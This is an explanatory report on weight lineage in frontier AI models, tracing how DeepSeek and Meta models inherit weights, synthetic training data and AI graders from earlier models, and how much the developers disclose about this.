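# Weight inheritance across frontier AI models and what developers disclose about it

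## What it means for a new model to inherit an old one's weights

A large AI model like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network does something useful, and the final weights determine how the model behaves. A developer starting a new model can set its weights to random values, or it can load the weights of a model it already has and continue training from there. In the second case, the new model inherits the old one's weights. A product's weight lineage is the chain of saved models behind it, each the starting point for the next.

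A model's name and version number don't show customers where its weights came from. DeepSeek, Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI differ a good deal in how much they publish about this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by over 100 independent experts, describes public knowledge of how most advanced models are developed as limited. A model's ancestry matters because traits from early training can outlast later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models trained early on with favourable text about AI stayed better aligned than the comparison models, even after all of them had gone through identical later training.

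### From random numbers to a product

Training has two main parts. In pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, often with images and audio mixed in. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any piece of text but does not yet act as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by giving it worked examples to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) and then rewarding good answers it produces itself (reinforcement learning). Throughout training, they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Any checkpoint can be the starting point for another training run, and a model trained this way inherits the checkpoint's weights.

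Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published nearly everything, including the intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the stages of training for the larger model, which has 32 billion weights. The team first trained it on 5.5 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). "Midtraining" followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. The team then used another 100 billion tokens to train the model to handle long documents, and post-training came after that. Midtraining consisted of two parallel runs from one checkpoint, and the team averaged the two resulting sets of weights to get the model it kept. A lineage can therefore fork and rejoin, so it is not always a simple chain.

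Pretraining and its two follow-on stages took about 47 of the roughly 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the first finished model. Ettinger and colleagues put the total cost at $2.75 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) attributes an even larger share to pretraining, with 2.664 million of 2.788 million chip-hours, compared with about 5,000 for post-training. Those figures exclude earlier research and trial runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of a leading commercial system built from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. These costs give a company a reason to use a good base model more than once.

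### Ways to make a successor

The least disruptive way to build a new model from an old one's weights is to leave the base model alone and do more, or different, post-training. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 this way, from the base model of DeepSeek-V3. For Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an even clearer example, the team extended its best reinforcement-learning run by 21 days on 224 chips. The extension used about 12% as much chip time as the main pretraining run, so post-training compute is no longer negligible the way it was for DeepSeek-V3. It raised the model's score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1.

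A developer can also resume large-scale text prediction from an existing checkpoint, using new material. This is called continued pretraining, and developers often use it to improve a model in a language it handles poorly. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists two models of 70 billion weights that show how much less compute this takes than training from scratch. Apertus-70B, a Swiss model trained from scratch, took about 15 trillion tokens and some 6 million chip-hours. Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B, which adapts one of Meta's Llama models to South-East Asian languages, took 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining plus some instruction tuning, and about 76,000 chip-hours. The comparison is rough because the chips differ, and the second figure leaves out the compute Meta used to train the original model.

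The same caution applies to results on quality. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) compares two networks with the same design. One started from TinyLlama, a small model trained mainly on English, and scored 27.1 on a Portuguese benchmark. The other started from random weights, was trained on 120 billion Portuguese tokens and scored 11.7. The inherited weights helped, but they also reflected a great deal of earlier training that the other network never had.

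Sometimes the new model is a different size from the old one. To make a smaller model, a developer can prune a trained network by removing weights, channels or whole layers, then retrain what is left. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared this with training from random weights. They pretrained a network of 8 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, cut it by half with several methods, and retrained each pruned network on 50 billion tokens. Every pruned network beat a network of the same design trained from random weights on the same 50 billion tokens. When the networks trained from random weights got all 250 billion tokens that the pruning route had used, one beat its pruned counterpart that had lost whole layers, with 66.2% average accuracy against 64.4%. A pruned network that had lost only individual weights stayed slightly ahead of its counterpart (68.1% against 67.2%).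 When about four fifths of the network was cut away, the advantage over the 50-billion-token run also nearly vanished.

A larger model can also inherit the weights of a smaller one. One common method, upcycling, turns a "dense" network into a mixture-of-experts, a network with many interchangeable parts of which only a few run for any given token. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes splitting a layer of the old model into pieces, duplicating them, and setting up the routing so that the enlarged network gives the same output as the old one at the start of training. The copies can then diverge and specialise as training continues. *Marco-MoE* (2026) describes a family of multilingual models made with a refined version of this method. Such a model looks new from outside because it has a new architecture and parameter count, but its first checkpoint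 is a rearranged copy of the older model's weights.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, without copying the teacher's weights. The teacher can belong to another company, and the student can have a completely different design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who used as few as 1,000 outputs of a top model to fine-tune a highly capable one. The student's own weights may have started out random or come from a third model, so knowing that a model was distilled is not enough to tell where its weights began.

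That leaves training from scratch, where every weight starts out random.

### Why developers start again

Developers still pay for new pretraining runs partly because the savings from reusing weights shrink as models get larger and train for longer. *μpscaling small models* (2026) reports a favourable case, in which a small, widened GPT-2-type network matched one trained from scratch using 17% of the computation, or 45% counting the parent's training. But *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) finds that doubling the size is the most reliable step, that beyond some growth factor a random start is more efficient, and that the gains are largest below 20 training tokens per weight. Olmo 3 32B was trained on about 170 per weight. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) finds that the larger the parent is and the longer it was trained, the less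 there is to gain from growing it. These experiments are small next to a commercial training run, so the exact thresholds may not carry over, but the results count against relying on one heavily trained base indefinitely.

Some changes also make old weights hard to reuse. A network keeps a separate set of weights for each token in its vocabulary, so if a developer changes the vocabulary of the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, many of those weights no longer correspond to anything. A new architecture may have no place for the old layers. Continued pretraining can add recent or better text, but nobody has a dependable way to remove what a base model learned the first time, so a developer that is unhappy with its old data may prefer to train from scratch.

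A base model also has limits that post-training does not easily lift. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper, acknowledges in its conclusion that the model knows less about the world than the leading closed models, and attributes this to less total training computation.

### Weights, text and graders

A model that starts from random weights can still take a lot from its predecessors, because weights are only one of three channels of inheritance. The second is synthetic data, which is training text written by earlier models. The third is grading. In reinforcement learning, the grader that decides which answers to reward is often another AI model, either a reward model trained to give scores or an ordinary chatbot instructed to act as judge. Training pushes the new model towards whatever the grader rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake.

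Training "from scratch" rules out only the first of these channels, as Olmo 3 shows. By Ettinger and colleagues' running count, the 32-billion-weight model had been trained on 5.5 trillion tokens by the end of its first stage, which is exactly the length of that stage. That implies it started from random weights, with none carried over from OLMo 2. But it drew heavily on other models through the other two channels. QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, generated many of the worked examples in mathematics and code, and DeepSeek R1 generated those for chat and safety. OLMo 2 generated exercises for the long-document stage, so the base model was trained on synthetic text too. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B supplied the "good" answers in a stage that trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and it also judged open-ended chat during reinforcement learning. Even the tokenizer came from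 OLMo 2, whose developers had derived it from one of OpenAI's.

The team filtered the examples. Among other things, it removed answers that mentioned other AI developers or gave the model a name other than Olmo. This kind of filter easily catches another model's name, but reasoning habits and blind spots copied from that model are much harder to filter out.

To distinguish the channels more easily, suppose a company sells a model called Heron 1, then Heron 2, then Heron 2.1.

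| Release | Where the weights start | Who writes the worked examples | What grades the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 1 | Random values | People | A reward model trained on human ratings |
| Heron 2 | The base model of Heron 1 | Heron 1 | The same reward model |
| Heron 2.1 | Random values | Heron 2 | Heron 2, acting as judge |

Heron 2 gets the big launch, and underneath it is the old base with new post-training. Heron 2.1 sounds like a bug fix, and every weight in it is new. (The company wanted a different tokenizer and its marketing department was saving the number 3.)

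Suppose Heron 1's pretraining data contained thousands of pages of bad medical advice. Heron 2 starts with whatever Heron 1's base model absorbed from those pages, although post-training may hide it. Heron 2.1 does not start with it, provided the company cleaned the new pretraining data, but it can still pick up some of the advice if Heron 2 repeats it in the worked examples or rewards it when grading. Or suppose the human raters preferred flattering answers. The reward model learns that preference and trains both Heron 1 and Heron 2 to flatter. Heron 2 then writes the examples for Heron 2.1 and grades its answers. The company can truthfully say that it trained Heron 2.1 from scratch, but a buyer would be wrong to conclude that the model is free of the earlier models' tendency to flatter.

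Real version numbers are no more informative. Olmo 3.1 Think came from a longer run of the same reinforcement learning used for Olmo 3 Think, whereas *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a point release that went through four stages of continued pretraining. Both developers explained what they did, but readers could not have learned from ".1" and ".5" alone which part of the training had changed.

### Four grades of evidence

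Claims about a model's ancestry rest on very different kinds of support, which fall into four grades.

Some come from the developer, in a paper, a legal filing or a model card (the document that describes a model's training, tests and limits). The developer is the only party certain to have access to the facts, but it also chooses its words, and a phrase like "our new model" could refer to a model made by any of the methods described above. If the developer doesn't mention inheritance, the model may or may not have inherited weights.

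When a company releases a model's weights, outsiders can compute a weight fingerprint, a statistic that shows whether two models share an ancestor, without asking permission. If a sound test contradicts a press release, the test is better evidence. Such tests can't be run on a model whose weights and outputs are unavailable, and they reveal little about who wrote the training data or graded the answers.

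A third group is inferred from outside signs such as a model's tokenizer, its knowledge cutoff, its price and speed, or a tendency to identify itself as another company's model. These signs are suggestive but easy to read too much into. Olmo 3 and OLMo 2 share a tokenizer but, judging by the developers' token count, not weights. A model that gives the wrong name may be a relabelled copy of another model, or it may only have trained on that model's answers, which is why the Olmo team searched its data for such names.

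The weakest claims come from unnamed sources, usually company insiders speaking to a journalist. For some closed models, there is no stronger evidence. The insider may well be right, but readers cannot check the claim or tell how much of the training the insider saw. Even an honest insider may use "new model" as loosely as the company's marketing does.

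## DeepSeek: one pretrained base under a year of releases

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its main models and describes their training in long technical papers, so the models' lineage is easier to trace than that of most rivals' models. Between December 2024 and December 2025, it released nine models, whose names suggest two families (V and R) and several generations. All nine descend from one base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base.

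According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3-Base started from random weights and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The later V3 models have the same total and active weight counts. This suggests shared ancestry but doesn't prove it, because a developer can train a new network with an old design. DeepSeek's own descriptions of each release are better evidence.

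| Release | Starting weights | Training added | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base and V3 (December 2024) | Random values | 14.8 trillion tokens, a short extension to longer documents, then post-training for V3 | Stated by DeepSeek |
| R1-Zero and R1 (January 2025) | V3-Base | Reinforcement learning; for R1, also about 800,000 worked examples | Stated by DeepSeek |
| V3-0324 (March 2025) and R1-0528 (May 2025) | V3-Base | New post-training, token count undisclosed | Stated in DeepSeek's release notes |
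| V3.1-Base and V3.1 (August 2025) | V3-Base | 839 billion tokens, then post-training for V3.1 | Stated by DeepSeek |
| V3.1-Terminus (September 2025) | V3.1-Base or V3.1 | Undisclosed | Inferred |
| V3.2-Exp (September 2025) and V3.2 (December 2025) | A base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus | About 946 billion tokens, then post-training | Stated by DeepSeek |
| V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) | Probably random values | 32 and 33 trillion tokens, then post-training | Token counts stated, starting point inferred |
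| V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | Random values | 45 trillion tokens, then post-training | Stated in DeepSeek's model card, as reposted by others |

### R1 and the loops in the family tree

DeepSeek made R1-Zero to see whether reinforcement learning alone could teach a base model to reason. It started from V3-Base, skipped the usual worked examples, and trained the model on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a simple program could check. The resulting model reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

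DeepSeek trained R1 in four steps, according to its R1 paper. It first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand long, readable solutions, some of them cleaned-up outputs of R1-Zero, and then applied reinforcement learning. The resulting model wrote many solutions. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 good ones and added about 200,000 examples on other subjects. In the third step, it returned to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on all of these examples, so R1 was trained on text from the second-step model but did not inherit its weights. The fourth step was another round of reinforcement learning.

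Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as confirming that R1-Zero and R1 started from V3-Base, and that R1's training reused some of V3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek also used V3 to judge candidate answers against reference solutions when a simple program could not.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3, the assistant released in December 2024, learned to reason partly from examples written by an early, internal model of the R1 series. DeepSeek then used V3 to help make the full R1, which it released in January 2025. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote V3's examples for subjects such as creative writing and simple questions, and people checked the results.

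V3 and R1 are two of the models whose weights descend from V3-Base, and each was also trained with examples or grades generated by the other. An unusual behavior found in both could therefore come from their common base or from either model's role in training the other, and the weight lineage alone can't show which.

Stanford CRFM quotes DeepSeek as acknowledging that the web pages it crawled for pretraining included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek added that it did not deliberately include synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pretraining. All the later V3 and R1 models started with whatever V3-Base had learned from those pages.

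DeepSeek also used R1's outputs to train smaller models built on other companies' weights. One is R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose base is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, according to *DeepSeek V3.1 Base*, a catalogue page from OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models. These smaller models have R1's name but none of its weights. Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1, by contrast, is R1 with further training.

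DeepSeek updated both branches in the spring of 2025. In its Chinese-language release notes, it said V3-0324 and R1-0528 were built on the same December 2024 base and attributed the improvements to post-training. It did not give the number of tokens.

### V3.1 and V3.2: more pretraining on the same base

V3.1, released in August 2025, merged the two product lines into one model that can answer at once or reason first. DeepSeek states in the V3.1 model card that it built V3.1-Base on the original V3 base checkpoint, then post-trained that base to produce V3.1. R1, R1-0528 and V3-0324 are therefore side branches whose weights DeepSeek did not carry forward in its main line. DeepSeek may have used their answers in V3.1's post-training data, but it does not disclose in the card who wrote that data.

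The added pretraining taught the model to handle longer documents. DeepSeek had already done this for V3 in two phases, first with text up to about 32,000 tokens long and then up to 128,000. For V3.1 it collected more long documents and made the first phase ten times as long, at 630 billion tokens, and the second 3.3 times as long, at 209 billion. These figures imply that V3's original phases used about 63 billion tokens each. The two new phases total 839 billion tokens, which is 5.7% of the 14.8 trillion used in V3's original pretraining.

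This share understates the computation the V3.1 extension required, because a network does more work per token when the text is longer. V3's original extension took about 119,000 chip-hours, 4.5% as many as the main pretraining run, though it used less than 1% as many tokens. If the V3.1 extension took the same average chip time per token, it used nearly 30% as much chip time as the original pretraining. DeepSeek has not published the actual figure, but it was probably lower, since three quarters of the new tokens came in the first phase, which used shorter texts and presumably took less chip time per token.

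V3.1-Terminus, released a month later, is the least documented of these releases. OpenRouter describes it as an update that fixed problems users had reported, such as inconsistent language. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus Overview* (2025) calls it "an updated checkpoint of the DeepSeek-V3 family". Neither description makes clear whether DeepSeek post-trained V3.1-Base again or continued training from the finished V3.1.

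DeepSeek next changed the architecture but kept the weights. An ordinary model of this type compares each token with every earlier token, which takes a lot of compute in long texts. DeepSeek Sparse Attention adds a small component, called an indexer, that scores the earlier tokens so that the main network attends only to the most relevant ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes how the company added the indexer to a base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus. It first froze the existing weights and trained only the indexer, for 2.1 billion tokens, to predict which tokens the original network would have attended to. Then it switched to sparse attention and trained all the weights for another 943.7 billion tokens. DeepSeek released the resulting model, V3.2-Exp, in September 2025. V3.2 followed in December with exactly the same architecture, and DeepSeek reports the same continued training for it, so the two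 very likely share a base.

The full sum for V3.2 looks like this:

| Training | Tokens | Share of V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| V3.1 extension, first phase | 630 billion | 4.3% |
| V3.1 extension, second phase | 209 billion | 1.4% |
| V3.2 sparse-attention training, both stages | 945.8 billion | 6.4% |
| Total added | 1,784.8 billion | 12.1% |

V3.2 had trained on about 16.6 trillion tokens, excluding V3's own short extension and all post-training, and 89% of those tokens were from the 2024 run. The total assumes that Terminus involved no further large-scale text training, which fits the published descriptions, though DeepSeek has not said so.

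An 11% share of newer text can still change a model a great deal, especially when the model is trained on it last. Post-training also grew, from about 0.2% of the pretraining cost for V3 to more than 10% for V3.2, according to DeepSeek's figures. An auditor who knows the common base knows where V3.2 started, but V3.2 may behave quite differently from V3.

Secondhand model descriptions tend to omit parts of this history. OpenRouter lists V3.1-Base as trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is the figure for V3 and omits the additional 839 billion. *DeepSeek V4*, a third-party comparison page, lists V3.2 as trained on 14.8 trillion plus 943.7 billion tokens, omitting the same 839 billion. NVIDIA puts Terminus in a range of 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which is less than V3-Base alone used. These pages are useful for finding a model's size or price, but they are poor evidence of its ancestry.

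OpenRouter also lists a knowledge cutoff of March 2025 for V3.1-Base, three months after V3-Base came out. If that date is right, training the old base on the extra documents moved its cutoff forward, and an outsider would have been wrong to take the later cutoff as a sign of fresh pretraining.

### V4 and V4.1

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 as two models, V4-Flash with 284 billion weights and V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes separate pretraining runs of 32 trillion tokens for Flash and 33 trillion for Pro. Its pretraining chapter does not use the words "from scratch" or state, as the V3 report does, that the weights started at random. The report also describes designs that V4 inherited from V3, but a model can reuse a design without reusing weights.

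The training schedule strongly suggests that DeepSeek trained V4-Flash and V4-Pro from scratch. DeepSeek began with sequences of only 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages to a million, although V3.2 could already handle 128,000. It also used dense attention for V4-Flash's first trillion tokens, and for longer with V4-Pro, before introducing sparse attention, which V3.2 already had. There would be little reason to do either if the models had started from V3.2's weights. Each training run was also about twice as long as all of V3.2's training.

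V4-Pro has 61 layers and a main internal width of 7,168, both identical to V3's, and it uses V3's tokenizer with a few special tokens added. So DeepSeek could in principle have copied some of V3's weights into the new network and enlarged the rest. Nothing in the report suggests that it did, and V4-Flash, with 43 narrower layers, matches V3 far less closely. The weights of V3 and V4 are both public, so outsiders can test for copying with a weight fingerprint. Until someone does, it is a well-supported inference that V4 came from a new pretraining run, but DeepSeek has not said so explicitly.

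V4 has new weights but still inherits from V3 through its data. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a corpus built on V3's pretraining data, with more long documents, more languages and new filters to remove mass-produced machine text. A flaw in V3's data could therefore carry over to V4 if the filters missed it.

DeepSeek tested the base models under the same conditions, before any post-training. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, V3.2's base scored 28.3, V4-Flash's 30.1 and V4-Pro's 55.2. These scores are relevant to DeepSeek's earlier explanation that V3.2 knew less than the leading closed models because it had used less training computation. The gain came mostly with the much larger V4-Pro, so the new training run alone can't explain it. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, V3.2's base still led, with 63.9 to V4-Pro's 59.2.

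To post-train V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialists from the base model for fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, using worked examples and then reinforcement learning. A single new model then learned from all the specialists by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and training moves its word choices towards those its teachers would have made. This combines the specialists' skills in one model without copying or averaging their weights. On-policy distillation replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage that DeepSeek had used for V3.2.

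DeepSeek appears to have made two summer releases, V4-Flash-0731 and V4-Pro-0813, by applying new post-training to its April bases, though the available descriptions come from third parties. OpenRouter calls V4-Flash-0731 a "re-post-trained revision" and lists an experimental version that can also read images. For V4-Pro-0813, NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* gives only the V4 family's shared pretraining figure of more than 32 trillion tokens and does not clearly identify the starting checkpoint.

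In September, DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash as the smallest member of a new architecture family, made with new pretraining methods. Its main network has 552 billion weights, nearly twice as many as V4-Flash. In the model card, as reposted in AMAImedia's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, DeepSeek states that it trained the model "from scratch" on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. DeepInfra, which hosts models for others, reproduces the same sentence. V4.1-Flash is therefore an entirely new base, whereas V3.1 was an old base with more training, although the version number rose by 0.1 in both cases.

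Customers can be switched from one lineage to another without choosing to. OpenRouter's "DeepSeek Flash Latest" option always redirects to the newest Flash model, so customers who selected it when it led to V4-Flash now get a model with different ancestry. DeepSeek also retired V4-Pro at the September launch. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports that requests for V4-Pro will be billed at Flash rates until a V4.1-Pro arrives.

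### What DeepSeek tells the EU, and what it leaves out

EU law calls for developers of general-purpose models to document them, including any earlier models they modified. In late April 2026, DeepSeek's *Transparency* page listed documents for two models, V3.2 and V4. In the V3.2 document, dated more than four months after the model's release, DeepSeek (2026) enters "N/A" under "Model dependencies". On the next page, it explains that it added sparse attention to the V3.1-Terminus architecture "through continued training". The "N/A" entry omits V3.2's ancestors, but it may be legally correct, since the European Commission can treat a developer's own later training as part of one model's lifecycle.

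DeepSeek (2026) gives the same "N/A" for V4, so the field does not distinguish a model with a documented predecessor from one that probably started from random weights.

DeepSeek titles both documents "Technical Documentation" and calls them model cards. Neither states that it is the public summary of training content that the law also requires. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that grades such summaries, gives DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for both transparency and usefulness. In its table, only Midjourney's image and video models and Microsoft's Phi-4 have a lower transparency grade. The table has no entry for V3.2 or V4.1-Flash.

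The two documents have the same data section. In it, DeepSeek divides its pretraining data into public and licensed material without naming a dataset or giving proportions. It says its research team produced the question-and-answer pairs for later training "manually or automatically", and that a small portion may be based on user input. The section does not mention R1, the specialists or any other model as a source of training text, although DeepSeek's technical papers describe such models at length.

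Those papers also have gaps. Outsiders can download the base models but not the pretraining text, so they cannot check how much of V3's corpus is still in V4's. DeepSeek reports that reward models guided the reinforcement learning of V4's specialists, but outsiders would need those reward models to find out which preferences they rewarded. DeepSeek has also not released intermediate checkpoints from R1's training or the internal R1 model that generated reasoning examples for V3, and it has not said which base that internal model came from.

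## Meta: separate pretraining between Llama generations, reuse within them

Meta published the weights of four generations of Llama models between February 2023 and April 2025. As is commonly claimed, it probably trained each generation from scratch and reused weights only for the releases in between, such as Llama 3.2, but it mostly leaves this implicit. Its papers describe "pre-training" a model on a given number of tokens. A developer could use the same words for a run that began from old weights, so readers have to infer from other details that a generation was trained from scratch.

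| Generation | Pretraining tokens | Vocabulary | Network | Support for a fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 (February 2023) | 1 trillion for the two smaller models, 1.4 trillion for the two larger | 32,000 | Dense, 7 to 65 billion weights | Inferred: no earlier Llama existed |
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | About 2 trillion | 32,000, the same tokenizer | Dense, 7 to 70 billion | Inferred from Meta's account of the training |
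| Llama 3 (April and July 2024) | About 15 trillion | 128,000 | Dense, 8 to 405 billion | Inferred, mainly from the much longer training |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | About 40 trillion (Scout), 22 trillion (Maverick) | 202,048 | Mixture-of-experts, 109 and 400 billion | Inferred from the new architecture, width and vocabulary |

Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, describe the first generation and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) the third. The other figures come from Meta's Llama 2 paper and Llama 4 model card. (Meta's papers disagree slightly about Llama 2: its own paper gives 2 trillion tokens, the Llama 3 paper 1.8 trillion.)

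### Would the old weights have fitted?

Meta probably trained Llama 2 from scratch. The Llama 2 paper describes a new and larger mix of data, and the 70-billion-parameter model has a different internal layout from the old 65-billion one. Meta is unlikely to have reused weights for some sizes and not others without mentioning it. The usual argument for a fresh start, that the old weights would not fit the new network, doesn't apply to the smallest models. These have the same number of layers, the same width and the same vocabulary in both generations, so Meta could have loaded the old weights into the new model unchanged.

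Llama 3 has a new vocabulary, which combines 100,000 tokens from OpenAI's tiktoken tokenizer with 28,000 added for languages other than English. Changing the vocabulary affects only a small part of a large network. In Llama 3 70B, the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back hold about 2.1 billion weights, or 3% of the total. According to Meta's configuration files, the layers in between have the same dimensions in Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, so in principle Meta could have kept 97% of the old network.

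The length of the training run is better evidence. Llama 2 was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, about an eighth of Llama 3's 15 trillion, so reusing its weights could have saved at most an eighth of the run. The experiments on growing heavily trained models suggest it would have saved less. The 405-billion-parameter flagship had no predecessor of its size to start from.

The inference is strongest for Llama 4. Its models are 5,120 units wide, which matches no Llama 3 model, and they use a new vocabulary and a mixture-of-experts design. Upcycling can turn a dense network into a mixture-of-experts model, but it normally keeps the original width.

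Llama 2 still influenced Llama 3 because Meta used it to help choose Llama 3's training text. For one quality filter, Meta described its requirements to Llama 2's chat model and had it judge whether web pages met them. Meta then trained a small, fast classifier on those judgments to score the rest. It also trained classifiers on Llama 2's labels to find pages with code and mathematical reasoning, and used a classifier based on Llama 2 to rank text in other languages. Consistent errors in Llama 2's judgments could therefore have affected which pages Llama 3 learned from, even if every weight in Llama 3 was new.

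### From Llama 3 to Llama 3.3

Within the third generation, Meta reused weights repeatedly and was usually open about it.

| Release | Starting weights | What Meta added | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Random values | 15.6 trillion tokens, an extension to longer documents, post-training | Inferred |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B (July 2024) | Llama 3 8B and 70B, or random values | Longer documents, more languages, tool use | Unsettled |
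| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B (September 2024) | A pruned Llama 3.1 8B | Up to 9 trillion tokens, with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as teachers | Stated by Meta |
| Llama 3.2 11B and 90B Vision (September 2024) | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | An image encoder and connecting layers | Stated by Meta |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | The base model of Llama 3.1 70B | New post-training | Inferred from Meta's statements |

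To make the two small text models, Meta cut parts out of Llama 3.1 8B and retrained what was left on nine trillion tokens. During retraining, the small models also learned to match the output scores of the full 8B and 70B models. *AdditiveLLM* (2025), an engineering paper that builds on the 1B model, also mentions both larger models as teachers. The small models therefore inherited weights and behaviour from the 8B model, but only behaviour from the 70B model. After so much retraining, the surviving weights may no longer closely resemble the originals.

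Meta changed the parent models much less when it built the vision models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the method, which Meta was still testing at the time. Meta trained an image encoder, then an adapter, a set of connecting layers that feeds the encoder's output into the text model. It deliberately did not update the text model's weights while training the adapter, so a Llama 3.2 Vision model is mostly a Llama 3.1 text model with an image encoder and adapter added.

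Meta released Llama 3.3 only as an instruction-tuned model, without a new base model, and credited its gains to better post-training. The model card lists 7.0 million chip-hours of training, the same figure as for Llama 3.1 70B. Meta appears to have carried over the parent model's total, so treating it as the compute for a separate training run would greatly overestimate what Llama 3.3 required.

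Meta's paper covers both the April and July 2024 releases under the name "Llama 3" and doesn't settle whether the July 8B and 70B models continue the April weights. The April models could handle about 8,000 tokens at a time. The paper describes pretraining at that length, followed by continued pretraining to reach 128,000, so the April models look like the July models before the extension. The added languages didn't require a new base either, since the April models had already trained on multilingual data, according to a footnote, though Meta intended them for use in English.

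The knowledge cutoffs could instead suggest a new pretraining run. *Profiling and optimization of multi-card GPU machine learning jobs* (2025) gives Llama 3 8B a cutoff of March 2023, while the July paper describes sources with knowledge up to the end of 2023. But newer text in a continued run would also explain the difference, and DeepSeek-V3.1's cutoff seems to have moved later that way on an old base. The chip-hours fit both explanations. Meta lists 6.4 million for the April 70B model and 7.0 million for the July one, which fits an extension of the old run if the second figure is cumulative, but a new run of the same length plus an extension would take about as many.

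Continuation is the simpler explanation, but it remains an inference. It could be tested, since both sets of weights are public and researchers have developed statistical tests for this kind of question and run them on Llama weights.

### Behemoth, the teacher nobody outside can examine

When Meta announced Llama 4, it released Scout and Maverick but not a third model, Behemoth, which was still in training. Meta said Behemoth had nearly 2 trillion weights, with 288 billion active for any one token. It credited the quality of Scout and Maverick to distillation from Behemoth, which it still has not released.

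Meta described the distillation procedure for Maverick. Ordinary pretraining uses only the token that comes next in the text, called the hard target. In this kind of distillation, the student also learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to all possible next tokens, called soft targets. Soft targets carry much more information than the single token in the text. After "the meeting is on", for example, the teacher might assign high probabilities to "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" and a very low one to "giraffe". Llama 4's training blended the two kinds of target throughout, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a later technical report from Meta.

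Meta calculated most of the soft targets during Behemoth's own pretraining, so it did not have to run the model again to produce them for each student. Behemoth therefore influenced most of what Maverick learned in pretraining.

A researcher who finds an odd behavior in Llama 3.2 1B can check whether its two teachers share it, because both are public. Nobody outside Meta can do this for Maverick, because Meta has not published its teacher, Behemoth. An odd behavior in Maverick could have come from Behemoth, the training text or Maverick's own post-training, and Maverick's public weights aren't enough to tell which. Even if Meta published Behemoth, a weight fingerprint would not help, because distillation does not copy weights.

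### Muse Spark and its "N/A"

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model of a new family, and kept its weights private. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as the product of a "ground-up overhaul" in which Meta spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining methods and software, with changes to architecture, optimization and data curation. Meta also claims that the new recipe needs less than a tenth of Llama 4 Maverick's compute to reach the same capabilities. It estimated this from a series of small models, so the figure applies to the recipe and doesn't show how Meta initialized Spark's weights.

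Fortune (2026) reports that Meta describes Spark as the first step on a "scaling ladder", where each generation validates the last. *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, in Ars Technica, calls the release "a clean break" from Llama. But a company can rebuild its software, change its strategy and still start training from an old checkpoint. *Life After Llama* lists Spark's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Given the new architecture, Meta's account most plausibly means that Spark was trained from scratch, though this is an inference.

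Meta's EU filing for Muse Spark, *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), lists "N/A" under "Model dependencies". In the European Commission's template (2025), that entry covers general-purpose models "already placed on the Union market" that the new model modifies. Meta would enter "N/A" if it had trained Spark from scratch, but the wording also allows that answer if Spark was built from an internal model that Meta never put on the EU market. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Image, an image model released in July, has the same entry.

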